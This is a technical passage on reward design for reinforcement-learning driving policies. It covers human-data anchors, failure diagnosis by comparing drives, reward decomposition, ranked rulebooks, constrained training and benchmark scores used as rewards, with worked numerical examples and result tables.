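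In interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the hybrid caused collisions in 0.5% of scenes, compared with 4.0% for the policy alone. Comfort rose from 28 to 46. The car reached its goal in 67% of scenes, down from 80%, and the overall score rose only from 47 to 48. In random scenes the hybrid beat both of its components against every kind of traffic.

The planner chooses among the policy's eight actions using the benchmark's own scoring formula, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark. It can't choose a gentle action if none of the eight is gentle, and its comfort scores were still far below PDM's. But an engineer can change the scoring criteria without retraining the policy.

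### Thirty minutes of human driving

Human recordings offer another way to supply what a three-term reward leaves out. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave each car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They then added human data in two stages:

1. They trained a network to predict what a human driver would do in each situation. This network, the *anchor*, learned from 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or thirty minutes in total.
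2. They froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the anchor in the situations that the policy met.

The quantity that training minimises is

PPO's loss + 0.075 × average of D(anchor, policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each action, it multiplies the anchor's probability by the logarithm of the anchor's probability divided by the policy's, and adds up the results. Suppose the anchor gives an 80% probability to braking at a junction and 20% to driving on. If the policy reverses these probabilities, D is 0.83. If it gives braking 70%, D is only 0.03. The penalty is therefore mild for small departures from human habits and much stronger for reversing them.

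The anchor drove poorly on its own. In traffic replayed from recordings, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. The table shows how it affected the self-play policy's results in 10,000 new scenes, also with replayed traffic.

| Result | Three-term reward alone | With the 30-minute anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
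| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with neither | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The anchored cars caused a third as many collisions as the unanchored ones, but they left the road more often, so the share of clean drives hardly changed. Their collisions were also milder. 2% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23% for the unanchored policy. The 2% figure is based on a few dozen crashes.

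The largest change was in pace. Unanchored cars finished their drives in 38 steps on average, and anchored cars in 64. Unanchored cars rush because the reward is discounted. At γ = 0.99, the point for arriving is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64, so the anchored car loses almost a quarter of that value by driving more like a person. A designer could try to slow the car with a speed term instead, but would have to work out a suitable speed for every bend, junction and gap in traffic, whereas the recordings contain examples of all of these.

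Cornelisse and colleagues also judged from example videos that the anchored cars left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions, but they did not measure these behaviours. The observation is still encouraging, because the Tartu cars never learned right of way, and human data can favour the convention that people use.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725. Using more than thirty minutes of recordings did not raise it further and made little difference to collisions. Ten minutes of recordings was too little, with at-fault collisions at 1.4% and clean drives down to 94.1%.

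The benefit is less certain when other drivers don't behave like those in the recordings. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions with replayed humans from 4.9% to 2.6%. With IDM traffic, it cut the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, but a three-hour anchor cut it only to 3.6%.

The method also used human driving beyond the thirty minutes. Its starting positions and goals came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or up to 125 hours of traffic. With the same anchor but only ten scenes for practice, the policy caused collisions in 14% of tests. Recorded positions are much cheaper to collect than good driving demonstrations, but the policy needed many of them.

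### Removing the goal reward

In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a much stronger model of human driving, trained on the large Waymo dataset, that took the whole scene as input. They tried using the model both to penalize differences from its behavior and to supply a reward term, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the car's action. This let them test which parts of the reward were still necessary.

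| Training signals | Realism | Distance from the recorded path, best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, collision and off-road terms | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal, plus reward for likely actions | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal, plus penalty for differing from the model | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| Collision and off-road terms, plus penalty for differing from the model | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The reward for likely actions did not help by itself. It pushes a car towards the single most probable action, whereas real drivers act differently from one another in the same situation. The penalty compares the probabilities of all the actions, so it preserves some of that variety.

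With the penalty in place, the goal reward was unnecessary. As with Lu and colleagues' reward, a parked car would get the maximum from the remaining terms, but the human model keeps the car moving. Removing the goal reward also removes a reason to speed.

The quality of the human model mattered surprisingly little. A small model with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. Like the 30-minute anchor, the small model seems to have served as a rough guide that reinforcement learning could improve on.

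### Rewarding the car for copying

Canevaro and colleagues went further with a reward for matching a recorded driver's position and speed. It has only two terms, but they measure almost exclusively how the car drives, so it is simple in a very different sense from the three-term rewards.

The position term shrinks exponentially with the car's distance from the recorded driver, where that distance is divided by how far the driver moved in the last step. At ten steps per second, a one-metre error counts as half a step's travel at 20 m/s and as five steps' travel at 2 m/s, so the car has more leeway on a fast road than in a car park. When Canevaro and colleagues used the raw distance instead, the score on reactive Val14 fell from 86.5 to 47.6, while removing the speed term lowered it only to 84.9.

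This reward does not suit self-play, because the recorded path may no longer be sensible once other cars react. If the car arrives at a junction a second late and another driver has already pulled out, following the recorded path could cause a collision. Canevaro and colleagues therefore trained only in replayed traffic. An anchor is more flexible because it predicts what a human would do in the new situation, but its predictions become less reliable as the situation differs more from the recordings.

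### What the recordings bring with them

Human driving data includes drivers' mistakes and recording errors. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the Waymo car's path from each scene, recorded while an expert drove it manually. The other vehicles' paths were noisier, and no one had verified how well those vehicles were driven.

Even the cleaner data may have passed a fault on to the policies. When the team replayed the expert drives in their simulator, 0.8% counted as leaving the road, rising to 1.2% once the actions were rounded to those available to the policy. The anchored policies left the road in 1.1% to 1.4% of scenes, about twice the rate of the policy with no anchor. The similarity could be a coincidence, but the anchor may have taught the cars to drive a little too close to the edge.

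An anchor also cannot distinguish a useful convention from a common bad habit. If most drivers roll through a certain kind of stop sign, the anchor pulls the policy toward doing the same, and a three-term reward penalises this only if a crash follows.

Realism scores can hide such faults because they compare a policy with the same kind of recordings. Chang and colleagues found that the Waymo measure scores a simulated car higher for repeating a collision caused by sensor noise in the recording than for avoiding it. In another scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and their simulated car received a low score for its use of the map even though it drove straight on and stayed on the road.

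The goals in three-term rewards can also reflect human decisions when they are the endpoints of recorded drives. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), a training framework for single cars in replayed traffic, shows recordings that end just before a red light, or in the middle of a junction where the driver stopped to let others pass. A car that heads for such an endpoint stops in the right place without having learned anything about lights or yielding. GPUDrive then removes the car from the scene, so it never has to decide when to set off again. V-Max instead gives the car a route that continues past the end of the recording, and its best policy completed 97.4% of the Waymo scenes.

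## Tracing a failure back to the reward

When a trained car drives badly, an engineer has fewer terms to check in a three-term reward than in a ten-term one. This is a practical advantage of simple rewards even if they don't lead to better driving. The advantage is limited because many failures start outside the reward function and engineers have tools for inspecting long rewards.

### Comparing a bad drive with a better one

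The loophole test from Knox and colleagues, which compares a bad drive with a minimally corrected version of it, extends to a general procedure:

1. Record the bad drive, including the value of every reward term at every step.
2. Write the nearest good alternative, which is the same drive with only the fault corrected. The simulated car must be physically able to drive it.
3. Compute the return of both drives, using the termination rules from training.
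4. If the bad drive scores at least as high, the reward function is at fault. If the good drive scores higher, suspect the training, the car's observations or the simulator.

It helps to do the third step twice, once with discounting and once without. If the good drive scores higher only without discounting, the discount factor is probably the cause. A reckless overtaking manoeuvre that happened to succeed may also score higher than waiting, even if overtaking earns less reward on average. When luck could explain the scores, the engineer has to compare averages over many runs from the same starting point.

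*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes an example of this kind of test from robotics. In a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, but two raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out the possibility that the learning algorithm simply tended to find strange movements, the researchers scripted two absurd policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the fault was in the reward.

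### A creeping car with a two-term reward

Suppose a car creeps along an open road at 1 m/s for all of an eight-second test, although the speed limit is 10 m/s. In the nearest good alternative, it accelerates at 2.5 m/s² to 10 m/s and holds that speed, covering 64 metres instead of 8.

If the reward is 1 point per metre, minus 20 for a collision, then ignoring discounting, creeping earns 8 points and normal driving earns 64, which is the correct order.

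With only these two terms, creeping could score higher than normal driving only because normal driving risks a crash. If the car crashed after four seconds and the episode ended, it would score about 4 points, so creeping would be the better choice only if the car crashed in more than 93% of its attempts to drive normally. An agent early in training may well crash that often, but then the engineer should look at the training.

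### The same car with an eight-term reward

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) trained a car on recorded traffic with an eight-term reward. At ten steps per second, eight seconds is 80 steps. Their coefficients make a useful example, though nothing suggests that their car crept.

Suppose the car normally drives well but imperfectly. Its acceleration counts as uncomfortable for five steps, and it slightly exceeds the speed limit for five steps. For ten steps it closes in on a slower vehicle, with a time to collision of 1.2 seconds.

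| Term | Reward per step | Creeping | Normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +0.2 for any forward progress | 16 | 16 |
| Comfort | +0.2 if comfortable | 16 | 15 |
| Speeding | −0.1 above the limit | 0 | −0.5 |
| Time to collision | Up to −0.2 below 1.5 seconds | 0 | −0.4 |
| Off the planned route | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the road | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running a red light | −1 | 0 | 0 |
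| Total | | 32 | 30.1 |

Creeping scores higher, so the reward is at fault, but it is harder to see which term to change. The comfort, speeding and time-to-collision terms all favour creeping. If the engineer deletes any one of them, creeping still scores higher, and if they delete all three, the scores only tie.

The underlying problem is the progress term, which gives 0.2 points for any forward movement, however small. It adds the same amount to both totals, so an engineer who looked only at the terms that differed would miss it. If the term gave 0.2 points per metre instead, creeping would total 17.6 and normal driving 26.9.

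A two-term reward could contain the same mistake. If the reward had only this progress term and a collision penalty, both drives would score 16, and the engineer would see the cause almost immediately because there would be nothing else to check.

A reward with two terms has one trade-off to check, while a reward with eight terms has 28 pairs, any of which could be out of balance. Comparing the two drives narrows the search, because four of the eight terms are zero in both. But an engineer can't always ignore those four terms. For example, the collision penalty is zero here because neither drive ended in a crash, but it could still matter if one way of driving is riskier.

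### When the good drive scores higher

If the reward ranks the two drives correctly, the failure could still have many causes. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists several. The observations may lack necessary information, the agent may not have explored enough, or the network may be too small. The learned predictions may not carry information about a distant reward back to earlier decisions. The test environment may also differ slightly from the training environment.

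One policy can fail for several reasons at once. Sisask and colleagues traced their Tartu cars' missed stop signs to the reward, but they traced most of the red-light violations to a difference between two simulators' rules. Tuning the reward's coefficients would not have removed those violations.

A simple reward can also look faulty when the problem is the optimisation, as CaRL's did until Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch. Comparing the trained policy's return with that of a clean, complete drive would have suggested this, because CaRL's reward gives such a drive the maximum score.

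Sparse rewards also make failures harder to diagnose. If a car earns a point only at its destination, its return is zero whether it hit a wall, took a wrong turn or never moved. The engineer has to learn what happened from other measurements. A reward with many terms already includes some of those measurements.

### Warning signs in the reward function

Knox and colleagues treat a loophole as a definite fault. The only case they identify in the driving papers of an agent learning to exploit one is the racing car that kept to the middle of the track. They also describe four warning signs that warrant a closer look but do not prove a reward is wrong.

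A missing term is one sign of a flawed reward, and simple rewards almost always leave something out. Knox and colleagues list things that people might care about in a drive, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on cyclists and local residents. If no term measures jerkiness, an engineer won't find the cause of a jerky ride by examining the coefficients.

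The more terms a reward has, the more likely it is that two of them measure the same outcome. For example, a reward might penalise both collisions and repair costs. Damage to the car then counts twice, while an injured pedestrian counts only once. Knox and colleagues suggest separating harm to people, damage to other property and repairs to the car. The eight-term reward above may have a similar overlap, since a car that leaves the road has probably left its planned route too.

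Knox and colleagues found incomplete descriptions of the reward in nine of the ten papers they studied closely. An incomplete description is a warning sign because the designers may not have thought the problem through. It also prevents other people from checking the reward.

The termination rule alone can determine whether a failure is traced to the reward. Suppose a car with the eight-term reward reaches a red light after two seconds, and the light stays red for the remaining six. The car totals 20 points if it waits comfortably and 31 if it runs the light and the episode continues, so the reward is at fault. If running the light ends the episode, the car totals only 7 points, and the reward correctly favors waiting.

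The last warning sign is trial-and-error tuning, in which designers train a car, watch it drive, adjust the reward and repeat. All eight teams that explained their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. This method can hide the cause of a failure. If a new coefficient improves the driving, the old one may have described the task wrongly, or it may just have suited the learning algorithm less well.

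Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may tune shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, because those terms are part of the training method. Designers may also change the true reward if watching the car teaches them something new about what they want from it.

### An experiment on trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how much a reward's success depends on the training settings, using a small grid world instead of a driving simulator. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, so it sometimes has to go and drink first. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

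Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by how well the agents did at the real task. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, ranked the versions again, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. For 107 rewards tested with four learning algorithms, including PPO, the values ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

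They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The results were poor for such a small problem:

- 53% submitted a reward that failed to describe the task for at least some positions of the food and water.
- Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts, 68% had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.
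- 97% added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn without it.

Most participants (83%) had judged how good each situation was by itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for the other two situations. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems reasonable. The creeping car is a similar case, because it collects the reward for moving forward 80 times, although 0.2 points seems harmless by itself.

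The experiment covers only one toy problem, so the percentages may not apply to driving. But a reward of just four numbers misled about half of the participants, which is evidence against assuming that people can predict what a short reward will produce.

Language models now do some of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, examines the results and revises the code. Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because the systems mostly adjusted the coefficients of a weighted sum and seldom changed its structure. A system that only adjusted coefficients would have trouble fixing the creeping car, because the progress term needs a different definition.

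### Separate predictions for each term

Many learning algorithms predict the total future reward of each available action. That total doesn't show whether a car swerved to avoid an obstacle or to get closer to its goal. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate prediction for each reward term. If Q_c(s, a) is the predicted future total of term c after action a in state s, the overall prediction is

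Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

An engineer can then compare two actions term by term. Suppose a car brakes for a cyclist. Compared with driving on, braking gains 3 points on the collision term and 0.2 on lane position, but loses 1.2 on progress and 0.4 on comfort. Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 1.6 points, so the collision term alone is enough. Such a short explanation is more useful when the reward has many terms, because a full list of differences could be hard to read.

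A test of the method used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The reward has terms for crashing, landing safely and using fuel, plus several shaping terms. The agent landed well, but the separate predictions showed that the shaping terms almost entirely determined its decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

The predictions also exposed a fault in the training. One version of the agent predicted large positive totals for terms that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small errors from the optimiser, which training then amplified. The overall prediction would probably have hidden the mistake, because the overall total can be positive when other terms are.

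These demonstrations come from the method's inventors, so they don't show how often the method would help other engineers. For the creeping car, the predictions for the progress term would be the same whether or not the car sped up, which should make an engineer suspicious of that term.

MacGlashan and colleagues extended the method to algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which GT Sophy's designers adapted for their racing car. They also measured each term's *influence*, which is roughly how much the chosen action would change if the term were removed. A term can have a large predicted total but little influence if that total is nearly the same for every action. But the network has to learn many predictions instead of one. A straightforward version performed worse than ordinary soft actor-critic, and matched it only after two changes to the training.

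PPO usually predicts the value of a situation, not of each action. Separate predictions for each reward term would therefore show the gains and losses expected in a situation, but not directly why a PPO-trained car chose one action over another.

The method also requires a reward that is a sum. Roach's five terms would suit it well, but CaRL multiplies progress by penalty factors, so it has no separate total for speeding or near misses. Roach's elaborate reward is therefore easier to inspect in this way than CaRL's simple one.

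### Comparing a reward with human rankings

An engineer can look for faults before training by checking whether the reward ranks drives as people do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this check into a score called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks a set of drives, and the engineer computes their returns with the chosen reward and discount factor. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

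(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. The full formula is Kendall's tau with an adjustment for ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In the paper's driving example, a successful drive is worth 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, so it averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points. The reward therefore ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank them the other way around. The reward matches people's rankings on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient can look good despite a disagreement about accepting a crash in one of every ten drives, because it counts all disagreements equally.

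Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the compared drives start from the same situations, so a designer can add shaping without lowering the score.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-and-thirsty task. The practitioners picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient.

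Designing a long reward from scratch was harder. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight coefficients of Lunar Lander's reward. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designer had seen the alignment score, and 20% when the designer had seen only the returns. The groups had six and five people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants adjusted their coefficients 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The score measures how far a reward departs from a person's judgment, but doesn't identify which term is responsible.

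Any such check also depends on which drives it includes. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let a program choose the driving scenes most likely to help a designer correct a reward. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing scenes at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the car to crash. An engineer looking for faults would probably have tested a busy junction first.

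### Evidence from driving

No published study appears to have tested directly whether simple rewards make driving failures easier to diagnose. Such a study would give engineers faulty policies trained on short and long rewards, and measure how often they found the real cause and how long it took. Delavari and colleagues found that experiments in CARLA usually cover only a few hand-made rewards, and they call for more systematic studies of reward design.

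The closest experiment is in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). In it, 127 people recruited online tried to work out the priorities of four simulated motorway drivers. The drivers could earn points for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Some participants watched short videos, while others saw still images with bars showing the total points predicted for each of these behaviours.

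The bars improved the participants' answers overall. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. About half of the people who saw the bars identified which action earned more (44% or 55%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the scenes), compared with 18% to 26% of those who saw the videos. This supports decomposition as a tool, but the participants were not engineers, the cars were not faulty, and all four reward functions were short.

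Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three cars trained with rewards of three, five and eight terms, where each longer reward contained all the terms of the shorter ones. All three reached about 97% accuracy on the test scenes, but their networks weighted the same information differently. The planned route received 33.5% of the attention in the five-term car's network and 16.4% in the eight-term car's. They suggest that engineers could use such measurements to check whether a reward has trained a car to use the right information. They did not use the measurements to find the cause of a failure, or test whether that was easier with three terms than with eight.

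## Ranked rules, benchmark scores and learned rewards

Finding a badly chosen coefficient after training takes a lot of work, so some designers try to avoid setting them by hand. They can rank the requirements, set a limit on each violation, borrow a benchmark's scoring formula, or have another model do the scoring. All of these methods still involve trade-offs, but the trade-offs are easier for an outsider to find and check in some methods than in others.

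### Swerving or braking

Suppose a van stops suddenly, and the car behind it can brake in its lane or swerve across a solid line. The reward function subtracts 20 points for a collision and 0.5 for each second over the line.

| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 4% | 1% |
| Time over the line | 0 s | 2 s |
| Expected points | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Braking scores higher under the weighted sum, although it makes a collision four times as likely as swerving does. Under a ranking that puts collisions above road markings, the car swerves, because the line matters only if the collision risks are equal. A designer could get the same choice from the sum by raising the collision penalty above about 33 points. But if the car had to spend 20 seconds over the line, the penalty would have to exceed 333. Under the ranking, the car would never accept a higher risk of a collision to avoid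 crossing the line, however long it had to stay over it.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the version of this idea used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule in a *rulebook* scores how badly a drive breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more seriously, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Designers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other, which gives the planner some freedom.

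The rules measure how serious a violation is because a car sometimes has to break them. If a rule assigned 1 to any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that had already exceeded the limit would have no reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid hitting someone.

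In one of their tests, changing how the rules were ranked changed which vehicle the car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when it suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in the oncoming lane and one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and it could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there.

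Many people would object to accepting a harder impact to avoid blame, but a lawyer or regulator could find that choice in the rulebook without knowing machine learning. Censi and colleagues think public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities for safety and liability.

A long rulebook is harder to check. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking leaves all existing preferences intact, but adding one higher up can reverse them. Designers may also combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, which means choosing coefficients again. *ScenicRules* (2026) automates some of the ordering by swapping the priorities of groups of rules until the ranking better matches people's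 judgements of example drives, so the order depends on which drives they judged.

Unranked rules are easy to understand individually, but combining them can have odd effects. The reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores for the traffic rules that apply in a scene, adds a small bonus for the share satisfied, and subtracts a penalty for departing from an expert's actions. If each rule scores 0 or 1, a car that runs a red light loses half of the rule reward when two rules apply, but only an eighth when eight apply.

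### Learning from a ranking

nuTonomy's planner compared complete paths. A reinforcement learning agent has to compare predictions, which contain errors and are almost never exactly equal. If a network predicts a collision risk of 1.00% for waiting at a junction and 1.01% for setting off, a strict ranking makes the car wait, perhaps indefinitely. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, warn that strict ranking can keep a car stationary for the sake of a negligible gain in clearance.

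Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding a tolerance. Their car chooses each action in four stages:

1. It rules out invalid lane changes.
2. It keeps the actions whose predicted safety is within a set tolerance of the safest.
3. From these, it keeps the actions that are close to the best at following traffic rules.
4. It chooses among the rest for comfort and speed.

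They trained the car in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at a junction between a major and a minor road. They compared it with a car trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards, testing each in 1,000 random episodes.

| Training | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranking with tolerances | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| The same, with a separate safety prediction for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

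Li and Czarnecki tried other coefficients for the weighted sum without much improvement, though they accept that a good set might exist. At one point in training, the weighted-sum car had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait until all the traffic had cleared. The ranking may not fully explain the ranked car's better results, because that car also used hand-written rules for the first and last stages and a separate network for each other stage.

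The tolerance is itself a trade-off between safety and the lower-ranked rules. In training it was 0.2, and a collision subtracted 1 point, so an action could pass the safety stage with a risk of immediate collision up to 20 percentage points higher than the safest action's. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety tolerance by hand before testing. In the example with the van, a tolerance of 2 percentage points makes the car swerve. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, both actions count as safe enough, so the car brakes to avoid crossing the solid line.

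Small concessions can also add up over a drive. The method guarantees only that the total loss stays below the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 20 points, far more than the penalty for a crash.

Abouelazm and colleagues ranked five objectives in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their method compares actions by the whole range of their predicted returns, not only the average. They tested it at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, the car trained on ranked objectives succeeded in 64% of episodes and collided in 35%, while one trained on a weighted sum succeeded in 43% and collided in 54%. Doubling the tolerance cut the first car's success rate to 46%, which removed most of its advantage over the weighted sum. Someone checking such a car therefore needs to know the tolerances as well as the ranking,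 and the tolerances are much harder to interpret.

### Setting limits instead of coefficients

In constrained training, the designer decides how often each violation may happen, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves this. It looks for a policy that maximises

J − Σ λₖ(Cₖ − dₖ)

where J is the average return, Cₖ is the rate of violation k, dₖ is the limit on that rate, and λₖ is the penalty's weight. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λₖ if the car is over the limit and lowers it if the car is under. Suppose the limit is one red-light violation per hundred drives, and the weight changes by ten times the difference. If the car runs a red light in 6% of drives, the weight rises by 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.5. It keeps rising until the rate falls to 1%.

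Such a limit is easy to understand, and a regulator could check it by counting violations. It also lets a designer set an acceptable crash rate directly, instead of searching for a penalty that implies one. But crash rates are hard to estimate when crashes are rare. Suppose the limit is one crash per 2,000 km, roughly the rate of the drunk teenagers described earlier. A car that crashed at exactly that rate would have no crashes in about 60% of batches of 1,000 one-kilometre drives.

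The limit can also act as an allowance. If running red lights saves time, the car earns more reward by running them up to the 1% limit than by obeying every light, because the penalty weakens whenever the rate drops below the limit. The limit applies to the average, so all the violations could happen at the same dangerous junction.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) reports a further problem with combining limits with GRPO, an algorithm often used to fine-tune large language models. GRPO generates several answers to the same situation, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the designer adds the penalties to the reward before this division, changing one weight also changes the effect of the others.

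For example, suppose progress, speeding and red-light violations vary independently within a group, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, so dividing by it gives each an effective weight of 0.58. If the algorithm triples the weight on speeding, the standard deviation rises to √11, or about 3.3, and the effective weight of the red-light penalty drops to 0.30, even though its assigned weight is still 1.

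Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each component separately and then apply the weights. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a set of mathematical problems, this kept the policies closer to their limits without making them worse at the task.

### A benchmark score as the reward

Many recent driving systems are vision-language models, large networks that learn from images and text and then plan a path from camera images. Developers usually train them to imitate human drivers first and then improve them with reinforcement learning. For the second stage, many use the PDM score from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings. The model plans four seconds of driving, and a simulated car follows the plan while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. *NoRD* (2026), which uses the score as one of three reward terms, gives the formula as

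PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays in the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC is the time-to-collision score and C measures comfort. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the benchmark measures progress relative to the path of PDM, the rule-based planner.

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
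| Careful | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fast and uncomfortable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Fast, with a near miss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Fast, with a collision | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As in nuPlan's score, good progress within a scene can make up for discomfort, because the formula averages the two, but not for a collision, which sets the whole score to zero. But training maximises the average score over many scenes, so higher scores in some scenes can make up for collisions in others. A model that always chose the fast plan would outscore one that always chose the careful plan as long as it crashed in fewer than about 8% of scenes.

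The formula is short and public, so anyone with the results for each scene can check a score. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) explains that the averages in published tables are not enough, because the benchmark multiplies the parts of the score within each scene before averaging across scenes.

Training on the full benchmark score gives better benchmark results than training on only some of its parts. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports scores on the EPDMS, an extended version of the PDM score, of 72.0 out of 100 with safety terms alone, 82.4 with progress added and 85.3 with comfort added as well. *HAD* (2026) reports 62.6 for a distance-based reward, 87.8 for the PDM score and 88.6 when training handled each metric separately. In both cases the reward and the benchmark measure much the same things, so the results don't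 show whether the cars also improved in other ways.

### What happens to the driving when the score rises

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines driving qualities that the PDM score omits or barely measures. For example, NAVSIM checks whether a car drives in the right direction but gives the result no weight in the score. The researchers built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on everything the score counts, but one plan in each pair went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres. The scores within each pair differed by an average of 0.00002.

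They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The first three measures in the table are out of 100. Heading jitter is the sum of the abrupt changes in a planned path's direction, so lower is better.

| Model | PDM score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (2 billion parameters) | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
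| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

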